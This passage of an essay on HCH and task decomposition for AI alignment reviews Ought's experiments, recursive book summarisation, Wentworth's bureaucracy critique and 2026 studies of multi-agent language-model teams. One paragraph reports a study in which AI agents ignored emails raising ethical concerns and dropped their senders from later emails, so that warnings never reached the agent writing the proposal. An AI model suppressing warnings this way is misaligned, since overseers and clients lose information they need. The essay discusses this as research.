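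All of these methods came from people who already knew how to solve the problems. Christiano and colleagues gave other reasons to think that real tasks can be divided. To compare two designs for a transit system, copies could study each design's usefulness, cost and risks. The copy working on cost could ask others to find similar projects, estimate what those had cost, and explain how the proposed design differs. The researchers thought copies would be easier to organise than human teams, because copies have no office politics and can work one after another when a job can't be done in parallel. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these problems, so the researchers thought teams of copies should too.

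### People who saw one page each

In late 2018, Ought tested the idea on people in seven one-hour online sessions, with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. They used Mosaic, a web application that showed each participant one page of a question tree at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Most of the questions came from the reading section of the SAT, the American college entrance test.

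A person working alone needs five to ten minutes for such a question. The group needed at least one to two hours, so it finished only a few of the questions it attempted. If everyone in a group of eight worked throughout, that would be roughly 50 to 200 times as much labour. Part of this was due to the set-up. Ought decided that the 90-second limit had made people frantic, and that restricting how much they could read and write would be better. It was confident that the group could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. It concluded only that dividing up thought in general seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and it suspected that the sessions had not reached the hardest part of the problem.

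Ought also ran a relay, in which one person after another continued the same piece of work from notes. In March 2019 it switched from having groups produce answers to having them judge answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Producing answers to interesting questions had required extremely large trees, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or an AI can already answer well, the group only has to tell good answers from bad ones.

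In the new experiments, a judge who could read no more than 650 characters had to decide what a music critic thought of an album. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly, and the other tried to pass off a false answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, so another judge had to decide which reply was honest. That judge could ask questions too, and the process continued until a judge could decide without asking any more. The experts could argue as they liked but could not misquote the review.

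These trees grew very large too. One ran for more than two months, with 22 people working on 42 subquestions, and still hadn't reached a verdict. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to pursue. It reported that it had not yet shown the method to be reliable, and that good strategies had not emerged from play as it had hoped. Instead, participants found tricks that suited album reviews. Ought decided that general strategies would have to come from a few people working on them intensively, preferably with a background in probability and logic.

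### Judging an argument one step at a time

The next experiment was simpler and easier to score. As Ought (2020) describes it, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument of up to two levels, in which subclaims supported the main claim and quotations from the review supported the subclaims. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence shown. The group accepted an argument only if every step passed.

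Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the judges as a group accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% when they had one level of quotations.

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, and chose them separately for each kind of argument. Under two other reported rules, accuracy on the two-level arguments fell to 59% and 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought also could not say whether two levels were better than one, which is what a defender of large trees most needs to know. It concluded that the method can detect some bad arguments, but that the judges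 disagreed so much that the results were brittle. It expected larger trees and better instructions to help, but had not yet tested either.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. Ebert calls them "rich kids" and "brats" in his review, which seems to support the claim, but he meant immature people in their twenties. Several remarks throughout the review make this clear, but the second expert couldn't fit them into a short quotation. In another case, a long paragraph described the main character's humiliations so well that it amounted to praise for the film, though no single sentence in it was favourable. In both cases the evidence was spread across the text, and anyone who saw only one piece had little reason to think it mattered.

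### Summarising books by parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to whole novels. Christiano was one of the project's managers at OpenAI. A simple program cut each book into sections, and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised them. The model then summarised batches of those summaries, and repeated this until one was left. With each section, it also received as many summaries of earlier sections as would fit. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text it was made from, so they didn't have to read the books. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same kind of data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

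The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, and just over 15% scored five. People's summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average they were much better. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Its summaries of whole books also scored well below its summaries of individual sections, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next. More training on the upper levels didn't help.

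Some of the errors came directly from dividing the book. The model was given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, and it reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues also mention mystery novels, in which a detail from an early chapter matters at the end. A tree whose members can ask follow-up questions could deal with this, because whoever learns the solution can send someone back to look for the clue. Follow-up questions may help less with a resentment that builds up through dozens of small remarks, each too slight for a chapter summary, because it is unclear what anyone would ask. Wu and colleagues doubted that even learning how to divide books would let a model solve every problem of this kind.

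These early results depended heavily on the models of the time. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at once, so a novel had to go through it in pieces. Later models can read a whole novel in one pass, although someone who hasn't read it still needs a way to judge the summary. Models also became able to do the work Ought had once given to participants. In 2019, Ought trained a smaller model, GPT-2, to split factual questions into web searches, and the system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. By 2022, Ought was publishing software and a tutorial for building programs out of many calls to a language model.

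### One piece that nobody can divide

Critics accept that some problems can be divided, and Wentworth points to assembly lines as proof. He asks whether people could solve a problem as hard as AI alignment and never meet a subproblem that they cannot divide without missing something crucial. One such subproblem could block everything that depends on it, even if people handle the other subproblems well.

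He also rejects the comparison with human organisations. A hundred people can do anything one person can do in a month, by letting one of them spend a month on it. Their success is evidence for the tree only if no member does a large share of the thinking. One commenter objected that start-ups with more employees tend to sell for more money. Wentworth replied that companies hire because they are already valuable, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. The commenter then wondered whether large companies are the ones whose problems can be divided, since the others would have no reason to hire. If so, their success is little evidence that problems in general can be divided.

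The scheme can still work when a subproblem can't be divided, if one worker can handle it alone. Repeated training could help, because after many rounds a model may be able to take in far more at once than a person can in a day. But the model learns only from groups that have already made some progress. The scheme can therefore get past an obstacle if a clumsy division still produces slightly better answers than no division, but not if every division misses the crucial point.

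Choosing how to divide a question may take the same understanding that dividing it was supposed to make unnecessary. In the clearest successes, someone who could see the whole task had already chosen the division. Christiano and colleagues wrote the rules for their five tasks, and Wu and colleagues decided how to cut up the books. When Ought left the choice to participants, the work was slow, and Ought ended up looking for a few people who could concentrate on strategy. For familiar kinds of question, a defender can fairly answer that a good strategy needs to be found only once and can then go into the library. But Yudkowsky's challenge was about inventing something new.

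The experiments with people are weak evidence against the scheme. One defender never expected a small group to solve hard textbook problems this way, and said Ought chose ambitious tasks because success would have been valuable, knowing that failure would prove little. Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* objects that analysing such a group requires modelling people as reasoners with limited computing power, and that no such model existed under which a scheme like HCH would work.

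Christiano's confidence came largely from a game in which somebody names a task that seems impossible to divide and he suggests a way to divide it. He found it very hard to get stuck. The critic who had asked about translation objected that if the group may do science, a defender can answer every hard case by saying that the group would invent whatever tools it needed. Christiano held himself to a stricter standard, under which the group should find whatever mechanism lets an ordinary trained network do the task, without reinventing a science first. He conceded that this would sometimes take trial and error. For example, if someone hides a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a box and shows only its inputs and outputs, the group eventually has to guess and check. He wanted to keep such guessing to a minimum, because a group that searches for whatever works runs into the usual dangers of machine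 learning again.

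## What is lost when memory passes through messages

Someone who spends a week guessing at the circuit in Christiano's box remembers her failed guesses, but also which outputs surprised her, which ideas she dropped only because she was tired, and which conclusions she is confident in. She could write some of this down, but much of it won't come to mind until it becomes useful. A single long-lived reasoner carries this knowledge into every later step, whereas a group of bounded imitators has only what somebody put in a message. The writer of that message had to choose what to include without knowing what later workers would need.

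A single reasoner's memory isn't perfect either. A programmer who took part in Ought's relay said that taking over from a stranger felt much like returning to their own project after a break, when they had to work out what they had been doing. A person working alone has to do this only occasionally, while in a relay someone has to do it at every handover.

### Reading time in a short life

As an invented example, suppose workers take turns at one problem. Each lives for ten minutes and adds half a minute to the time later workers must spend reading notes. The first worker has ten minutes for useful work, the second has nine and a half, and so on until the twentieth has half a minute and the twenty-first has none. The total is 10 + 9.5 + 9 + … + 0.5 = 105 minutes, and adding more workers would not increase it.

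If a life lasts L minutes and reading each predecessor's notes takes r minutes, the chain produces L²/(2r) + L/2 minutes of useful work. With half a minute of reading per predecessor, lives of 30 minutes would give 915 minutes of useful work, nearly nine times as much as lives of 10 minutes. But this assumes that people who live longer don't leave longer notes. If the notes grow in proportion, reading each predecessor's notes always takes a twentieth of a life. The chain then stops after ten and a half lifetimes of useful work, whether a lifetime is ten minutes or a day.

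The group could cap the notes at two minutes of reading, which leaves everyone eight minutes however long the chain gets. But at 250 words a minute, the notes can hold only 500 words, or five words for each of the first hundred workers. Sometimes one general statement replaces a hundred observations, as a law of physics replaces a table of measurements. Until somebody finds that statement, the workers have to delete observations without knowing which ones matter.

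A tree avoids much of this, because a worker with a self-contained subtask doesn't need the history of the project. Whoever sets the tasks has to read only the replies to her own questions, however large the tree below her grows. In strong HCH, nobody has to delete anything, since a short note can refer to a long one. But a worker will open the long note only if she has some reason to suspect that it matters.

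### A relay of programmers

Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 experiments, suggested testing short lives with a game, and Ought ran it from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both some mathematics and a computer program. One of the easier ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

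The first player received only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then someone who hadn't seen the problem, the notes or the code took over. The chain ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, but only 25 of the chains had more than five people. They solved four problems in 48 hours of work, or 12 hours per solution, although comparing this with working alone is unfair because most chains stopped early. The 48 hours amount to 288 turns, or about seven per problem. Each problem therefore got 72 minutes of attention on average, and a single person might have needed that long for one of the harder ones.

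The players made good progress when the notes gave them a clear next step. On one problem about prime numbers, the next step in the notes was to write a fast test for prime numbers, which a player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest. On the Prize Strings problem, the players quickly built on one another's work and got the answer. Another chain made 13 separate attempts at a problem and missed the correct answer by a hundred-millionth.

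Sometimes players opened a ten-page document that listed everything their predecessors had tried but gave no clear next step. One participant sometimes needed a full ten-minute turn to read the problem and the notes. Players began to label their notes so that others could tell what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up. A reader of Ought's account later suggested assigning the tidying in advance to one player in every few, since someone who expects to write code will start reorganising only after getting frustrated.

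The longest chain had 41 players, who together put in almost seven hours, a seventh of all the work in the experiment. They made a lot of progress on their problem, but one line of the program recorded the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the error was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

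Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had expected something like this before anyone played. He considered a puzzle that asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged into exactly five cubes, counting itself. Shlegeris thought he could probably solve it alone in five hours. Shah predicted that a relay would be more than 50 times slower, or more than 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. He thought explaining things would be hard even between two copies of himself, one of whom already knew the answer. He was more hopeful about problems that take one person 45 minutes, though he suspected that the fifth player might just ignore the notes and solve the problem.

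Wentworth later heard from a participant that this was more or less what happened, and that the notes were mostly useless. Ought's account is less negative, since it includes chains like the one that solved Prize Strings.

The cube puzzle shows how much a good idea can shorten a handover. Two numbers contain the same digits exactly when sorting their digits gives the same result. For example, 41063625 and 56623104 are both cubes, and both become 01234566. A player who thought of this could pass it on in one sentence, and the next player could write a short program that sorts the digits of each cube and looks for five that match. Until somebody has the idea, the players can hand over only a growing list of failed attempts.

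Adding more explanation can also hurt. Ought pointed to research in which people handed down strategies for using a tool. Passing on a theory of why a strategy worked could make the next person do worse, possibly because they stopped experimenting too soon.

Ought concluded from the relay only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient this way than one person working alone. It had not made a rigorous comparison, and it couldn't tell how much the choice of problems, the teams or the software was to blame. Players might have improved with practice. Shah said afterwards that he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even with harder problems. He also argued that AI copies would have an advantage over people, because developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas each person in an organisation has to learn it.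 Wentworth accepted this, but thought that anyone who relied on it should already be testing such methods on people.

### When a laser problem has a software solution

An engineer who commented on Wentworth's 2022 essay explained why design work is hard to divide even when everyone has plenty of time. Engineers split a product into parts by agreeing what each part has to do, so that other people can ignore how it works. Programmers call such a simplified description an abstraction, and say it leaks when the details it hides turn out to matter. In the commenter's experience, all abstractions leak. Ten people can design a better device than any of them could alone, but they have to keep explaining things to one another until they largely understand the same things. The commenter expected the project to collapse if a hundred people replaced those ten and each had a tenth of the time.

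In a previous job, the commenter worked on algorithms, lasers, programmable chips and customers' requirements all at once, without being the best person for any of them. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, or a problem with a chip went away when somebody realised that the customer needed something slightly different.

Suppose a team is designing a device that measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. One worker has to find a laser of a certain power, but the best one she can afford has half that power. She reports that the team needs a bigger budget. But averaging four readings halves the random noise, which makes up for a signal half as strong. The device takes 100 readings a second and the customer needs only 20, so the team can average four at a time and still deliver 25. The weaker laser is good enough, but to see this, someone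 has to combine what the team knows about the laser, the noise and the customer's needs.

Messages could bring these facts together if the worker reported the shortfall and whoever set her task asked a colleague whether software can cope with half the signal. But someone has to think to ask, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of parts. A design with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might affect each other, and 120 groups of three. A design with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

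An enormous tree of imitators has enough members to examine every group of parts. But a member who examines three parts has to understand all three, and that takes just as long if her life is short. Ten colleagues who spend half their time explaining things can spend the rest designing. With a tenth of the time and the same explanations to give, they would never get to the design. The argument therefore depends on how briefly someone can explain the relevant facts about each part. The facts about the laser fit into a few sentences once somebody knows which ones matter.

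In Wentworth's two-person example, a business owner who doesn't know the law needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know her business. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually write a better contract than the two of them together, even though people have had centuries, and strong financial reasons, to make such partnerships work. This is an observation from working life rather than a measurement, and it involves people with different training. Copies of one person would at least start with the same vocabulary and background knowledge.

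### A limit on what a message can carry

Part of the objection follows from a theorem. Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let Y be the right answer to a question, C everything that a single reasoner has in view, and M a message that somebody writes using only C. The information that C carries about the answer is I(Y;C), and the information that the message carries is I(Y;M). The data processing inequality is the theorem that

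I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

To see why it holds, imagine someone who reads both the context and the message. We can add up what she learns about the answer in either order:

I(Y;C) + I(Y;M|C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C|M).

The vertical bar stands for "given", so I(Y;M|C) is what the message adds for someone who already has the context. It adds nothing, because the writer had no other source of information about the answer. That leaves

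I(Y;C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C|M).

The last term is the loss in the handover, which is what someone who has read only the message could still learn from the context. It can be zero but not negative.

For example, suppose a lamp is on when its two switches are in different positions and off when they match, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Someone who sees both switches knows whether the lamp is on, which is one bit of information. If she writes down only the position of the first switch, her note records half of what she saw, but its reader still has an even chance of being wrong about the lamp. If she writes instead that the positions differ, the note is just as short and the reader can tell that the lamp is on. But that note won't help the reader if the next question is whether the first switch is up.

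*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies this theorem to teams of language models. If a team can answer from a message, a single agent with the full context can write the same message itself and answer the same way. So an agent that makes perfect use of its context can always do at least as well as the team.

In practice, models miss things in long or confusing texts, so they are in effect working from a damaged copy of C. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a damaged copy is better than a good message. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that teams will catch up when a single model uses its context poorly.

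The theorem also does not measure the work of extracting information. The number 4,294,967,297 has exactly two prime factors, and since the number determines them, a message that one of them is 641 adds no information in this technical sense, but it spares the reader a long search. Helpers in HCH are useful in the same way, since they have spent time working out what follows from things the original person already knows.

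The reasoner in the theorem may not exist, either. If a problem requires a thousand books, a thousand workers can each read one and send a summary, and the person at the top learns things from these summaries that were never in her context. She learns less than a single mind would know after absorbing all thousand books, but a scheme with short-lived workers has no such mind. Christiano already accepts that amplification can do no better than letting one person think for as long as they like. The inequality supports that limit, but it doesn't show how far below it a tree of workers will perform.

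### One model against a team with the same budget

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require chaining several facts, such as the population of the town where a certain film's director was born. They gave a single model and several kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the word fragments a model writes while it reasons. In the team that most resembles a relay, a planner breaks the question into steps, and workers carry them out in order with equal shares of the budget. Each worker sees the question, the plan and the earlier results, but not the reasoning behind those results. In another team, called debate, two agents answer the whole question separately and criticise each other's answers, and then a judge picks one.

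The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single model | Team working in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the results at 100 tokens, because that is too little for useful reasoning. At every higher limit, the single model did best on average. The sequential team never matched it, but debate nearly did. Both debaters saw the whole question and tried to answer all of it, so omissions from a message mattered less. Debate also used more of its token allowance. On the harder questions, with a 10,000-token limit, one of the models used about 4,500 tokens in debate and about 1,500 on its own.

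The clearest exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the harder questions, debate beat the ordinary single agent at every token limit. With 5,000 tokens, for example, the model answered 47.0% correctly in debate and 41.9% alone. But it reached 45.5% alone when asked to compare several interpretations of the question first, so much of debate's advantage may have come from encouraging the model to think for longer. The comparison is also less exact for the Gemini models, because their token limit is only a guide and their reported token counts don't match the reasoning they display.

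The researchers also looked at where each system failed, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash with a limit of 1,000 tokens. Only the single model was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the team wrote down the correct answer but then returned a different one. Usually, though, it never found the answer. It considered more people and places than the single model did and lost track of the conditions in the question, even though every worker was given the question.

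Tran and Kiela tested what happens when a model uses its context badly by damaging the text of its reasoning before asking for an answer. When they replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, the single model still beat the sequential team, 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the team won, 22.5% to 20.0%. But the single model stayed ahead when they instead added irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what happens in a long project. Random tokens in a model's own reasoning are an odd substitute for an overfull memory, so this test is weak evidence about when a team becomes worthwhile.

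The questions also suited a single model, because each one fits easily into a model's context. Even with a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single models used fewer than 2,000 on average. The experiment shows that dividing a task lowers accuracy when one worker could have done all of it. With stronger models and no token limit, that loss nearly disappeared. Gemini 3 Pro answered 49.1% of the harder questions correctly when working alone and 48.9% as a sequential team.

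### Two copies with half the facts each

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much is lost when information passes through messages. The researchers took 32 kinds of puzzle that a single model can usually solve, and split the facts so that neither half was enough to solve the puzzle. Two copies of a model received half each and could exchange messages up to 50 times. The collaboration tax is the score of one model with the whole puzzle minus the score of the two copies together. The researchers ran each kind of puzzle 50 times in each arrangement, with 11 models from seven companies.

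A single model also received both halves in the same awkward form the two copies saw. This separates the difficulty of fitting the halves together from the difficulty of doing it through conversation. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Type of puzzle | One model, whole puzzle | One model, both halves | Two copies, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes and other spatial puzzles | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Family trees, networks and other relations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
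| Timetables and other constraint puzzles | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A single model's performance dropped very little when it had to fit the two halves of a puzzle together. Between 80% and 86% of the total drop appeared only when two copies had to combine the halves by talking, even though most of the puzzles, such as a 7-by-7 maze with 49 squares, were small enough for a copy to send its whole half in one message.

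More capable models lost less when the puzzle was split between two copies. The weakest lost about half their score, while two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.93, compared with 0.99 for one copy with the whole puzzle. On constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because a real model given the whole puzzle doesn't make perfect use of it.

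Sun and colleagues found that conversations went wrong in four ways:

- **Making things up.** In one street-map puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns and listed walls in places where there were none. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls.
- **Not asking.** Two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle and never asked each other for a missing fact. They filled in one of 12 boxes correctly.
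- **Not combining the facts.** Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step through a maze and then stopped, without ever putting their two maps together.
- **Not checking.** In another maze, a copy of the same model drew a combined map with a wall in one square, proposed a route through that square, and ended the conversation before its partner could reply.

Two-thirds of the failed conversations had at least two of these faults. The researchers then added four instructions, one for each fault. The copies had to give a source for every claim, ask a specific question early, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and redo each other's calculations before finishing. The instructions recovered about 38% of the lost score, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. They helped most on constraint puzzles (about half recovered) and least on spatial ones (about a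 quarter). The conversations had fewer turns on average but contained 43% more text.

The results weaken the hope that copies will understand each other just because they are copies. A model and its duplicate can disagree about which number in a pair of coordinates is the row. But changing the instructions fixed a good part of the problem, and more capable models had less of it to begin with, so the loss seems to come more from poor conversational habits than from a fixed limit on teamwork. Sun and colleagues tested only pairs, so their results don't show how the loss grows with the size of the group. Their puzzles also have few enough facts that a careful pair could share them all. In a long project nobody can share everything, so each worker has to judge which facts her colleague needs.

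### Keeping each context short

Dividing a task can also help a model's memory. Language models reason less well as their context fills up, so one agent that does everything may overlook facts that are in its context. The important quantity is then the peak context length, the most text any one context has to hold.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of material and has five subtasks, each of which generates another 30,000. If it does everything itself, its context grows to 170,000 tokens. It could instead delegate the subtasks to five subagents, which are new copies with empty contexts. It gives each a briefing of 5,000 tokens and gets back an answer of 1,000. Each subagent's context then reaches about 36,000 tokens, and the main agent's reaches 50,000, because it holds the original material, the briefings and the answers. The largest context is now less than a third of what it was,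 but the contexts together hold about 230,000 tokens, because each briefing and answer appears in two of them.

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off on long computer tasks. Agents had packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. In one arrangement, the main agent loaded a package into its own context and followed the instructions. In the other, it handed the job to a subagent, which saw the package and a briefing but none of the main agent's other work, and returned only a final message.

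With packages that people had written for the benchmark, subagents did no better than a single context, and with some models they did worse. These packages contained useful knowledge but rarely specified what a job needed as input or what it should produce. The researchers then created new packages that specified both. For example, one job takes a security scanner's report and a minimum severity, and returns the software flaws that meet it, with the same details for each. With these packages, subagents did better than a single context, and the smaller models gained most. For the stronger models, subagents lowered the peak context length on more than 80% of tasks, though they used substantially more tokens in total. When the researchers filled the main context with descriptions of irrelevant tools, performance fell less with subagents than without them.

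This is good evidence that separate contexts can help more than passing messages hurts, and it fits the prediction that teams catch up when one context gets too full. But the contracts came from earlier successes. The researchers had an agent attempt each of 87 tasks three times. They wrote the new packages, which covered 64 tasks, from the successful runs, so they already knew what information each step needed.

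A team working on a new design has no successful run to copy. For the distance-measuring device, a natural contract would set the power of each laser pulse. A subagent given that contract would correctly report that no laser in the budget qualifies. The team would find the cheaper solution only if somebody who knew about averaging thought to question the contract.

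## Keeping one goal and one plan across many workers

In the team designing the distance-measuring device, nobody may have the task of asking whether the contract for the laser serves the customer. A single long-lived reasoner would ask this unprompted because she wants the device to work, and she would change her plan if a part turned out to be too expensive.

A written goal, a goal that a worker holds and a plan are easy to confuse. A written goal is a sentence in the instructions, such as "the customer needs 20 readings a second". A worker who holds a goal acts when she notices a threat to it, even if the instructions don't cover the case and nobody asked her to. A plan is a decision about what to work on and in what order, and in a long project someone has to revise it for months as results come in.

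In a tree of workers, it is easy to put the goal in everyone's instructions. In strong HCH, every subquestion can include a reference to the client's original request, though opening it uses some of a worker's limited time. It is harder to get every worker to adopt the goal. Each copy of Hugh wants to help whoever asked him a question, but he can't look after a client whose plans he hasn't heard about, as with the city charge on the diesel car.

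Hugh, at the top, keeps the plan. In the thought experiment his machine answers at once, so within his day he can order what amounts to years of work, read the result and change the plan. If he has time for ten questions, he can change the plan nine times, and each copy below him can do the same with his own part. When real workers or models carry out a project over months, whoever keeps the plan runs out of time, and a successor has to take it over from notes.

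Deep reasoning doesn't require every worker to have a goal and a plan. A worker who multiplies two numbers only has to get the product right. But a group inventing something will often start with a bad plan, and someone has to notice and change it. Since nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong, some workers also have to care enough about the result to report problems outside their own task.

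### An endless bureaucracy

Wentworth called HCH an infinite bureaucracy in his 2022 essay, which he described as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. Defenders had said that HCH's members, unlike real officials, would all be trying to help. Wentworth thinks most real officials are decent people who are also trying to help, and that their organisations work badly anyway.

He blames shortages of coordination and good interfaces. Coordination is scarce because few people are good at fitting together the work of many others, and those few are expensive. Interfaces are agreements about what each part of the work has to do. Goodwill doesn't make up for either shortage, as in his example of the business owner and her lawyer.

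### Which messages reach the top

Wentworth also argues that a large tree will select for messages that spread well. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores her question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If her argument is alarming or persuasive enough, the colleague who asked her will include it in his own answer, and whoever asked him may pass it on in the same way. People higher up receive messages from several branches and choose which to pass on. The messages that get furthest are the ones people find hardest to leave out, whether or not they are true, and this can happen even if everyone is honest.

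A tree that splits in two at each of 20 levels has 2²⁰ workers at the bottom, or about a million. If one in 10,000 of them sends such a message, there will be about 105. Each message has to get past 19 people to reach the top. Suppose that each reader passes on the five most persuasive messages 95% of the time and the other 100 half the time. On average, about two of the five will reach the top, but the chance that even one of the other 100 will is about one in 5,000. Nearly every such message that reaches the top is therefore one of the five most persuasive.

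The same arithmetic can favour true warnings. If each of 19 readers in a chain passes on true warnings 95% of the time and false ones 80% of the time, a true warning is about 26 times as likely to reach the top as a false one. But this assumes that each reader judges independently. In a tree of copies, an argument that fools one reader will probably fool the next, so 19 readers may be little better than one.

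Wentworth adds that people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers without meaning to, which makes the answers more convincing and helps them spread. When a commenter suggested letting the members run experiments, Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic, but he still expected people to avoid tests that might prove them wrong or to blame a failed prediction on another branch.

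*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated consultancies in which language-model agents emailed one another while preparing proposals for clients, such as a bank that wanted higher profits. Agents with narrow tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then left the senders off later emails. The agent writing the proposal therefore heard mostly from agents who had no objections. Human raters gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for proposals by a single agent.

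This supports Wentworth's claim that a group can filter messages badly even when its members have been trained to behave well. But he expected alarming messages to spread, whereas in the consultancies the warnings were lost. Which messages get passed on seems to depend on what the readers are trying to do.

### Would shared interests be enough?

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, objected that Wentworth was relying too much on human institutions. Economists' explanations of why organisations and markets work badly depend on people having different interests. Dai argued that if everyone wanted the same thing, most of these inefficiencies would disappear from the models, and the hierarchies in large firms would be puzzling. Copies of one person would have much less reason to work against one another.

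Wentworth had read some of the same research and drawn a different conclusion. He thinks a major difficulty is assigning credit, or working out which contributions made a result good or bad. Even a group whose members all agree and are all honest needs this information to know which work to continue and which to drop. Economists, by contrast, usually treat assigning credit as a problem of incentives, because people exaggerate their own share.

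Another commenter described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the housemates were spending hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. They then agreed that people could do as they liked, provided they estimated their risk and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The charge let each of them see how much a risk burdened the others. It wasn't meant to prevent cheating, since they trusted one another to report honestly.

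Dai accepted the example but said that working out such costs needn't be a serious problem for a tree with unlimited free labour. Wentworth doubted that extra coordinators would help much, because if they did, he would expect real organisations to spend far more on them. He conceded that managers may avoid hiring people who would compete with them for influence. Someone else proposed devoting 90% or even 99% of the tree's work to incentives, monitoring and training. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do this work itself, and that the work seemed about as hard as AI alignment.

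Dai also asked how experience with human institutions could show that credit would be hard to assign among copies. Wentworth pointed to start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked. Most of their staff shared the company's aims and weren't competing for credit, but they still had plenty of coordination problems. This is better evidence than the failings of a government department, because conflicts of interest were largely absent. But unlike copies of one person, the staff had different knowledge and skills.

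In a more controlled test, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave agents different users to serve. In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers each had an agent, and all the agents shared one overnight computing budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

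The researchers then added a team lead with no jobs of its own, while the other agents kept serving their separate users. Teams of every size did better, and teams of four and eight beat the single agent when the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value. Much of the loss that looked like a conflict of interest therefore came from nobody setting priorities, as Wentworth would expect. But a language model may accept a lead's decision against its user more readily than a person would accept one against their own interests.

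### Four differences from a human bureaucracy

Rohin Shah thought Wentworth's comparison with bureaucracies overlooked several differences. People in a typical bureaucracy don't share its official aims, whereas Shah imagined AI workers trained to pursue the task without a person's other desires. Wentworth asked why a system that imitates people would differ from them. Shah answered that even if the workers had human desires, identical workers would have less politics. Wentworth was mainly worried about selection, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Shah agreed that selection could become a major problem, but saw no good evidence that it was enough to make teams useless.

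The second difference was that developers need to design a way of cooperating only once, which Wentworth accepted as an advantage. The third was scale, since a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ members is so much larger than any human organisation that it might use very different strategies. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anybody can defend any idea by supposing that things change at some enormous size. Shah conceded that scale helps only if each larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one. He was confident that larger groups would do better because of the other differences and because he had a good opinion of small human teams.

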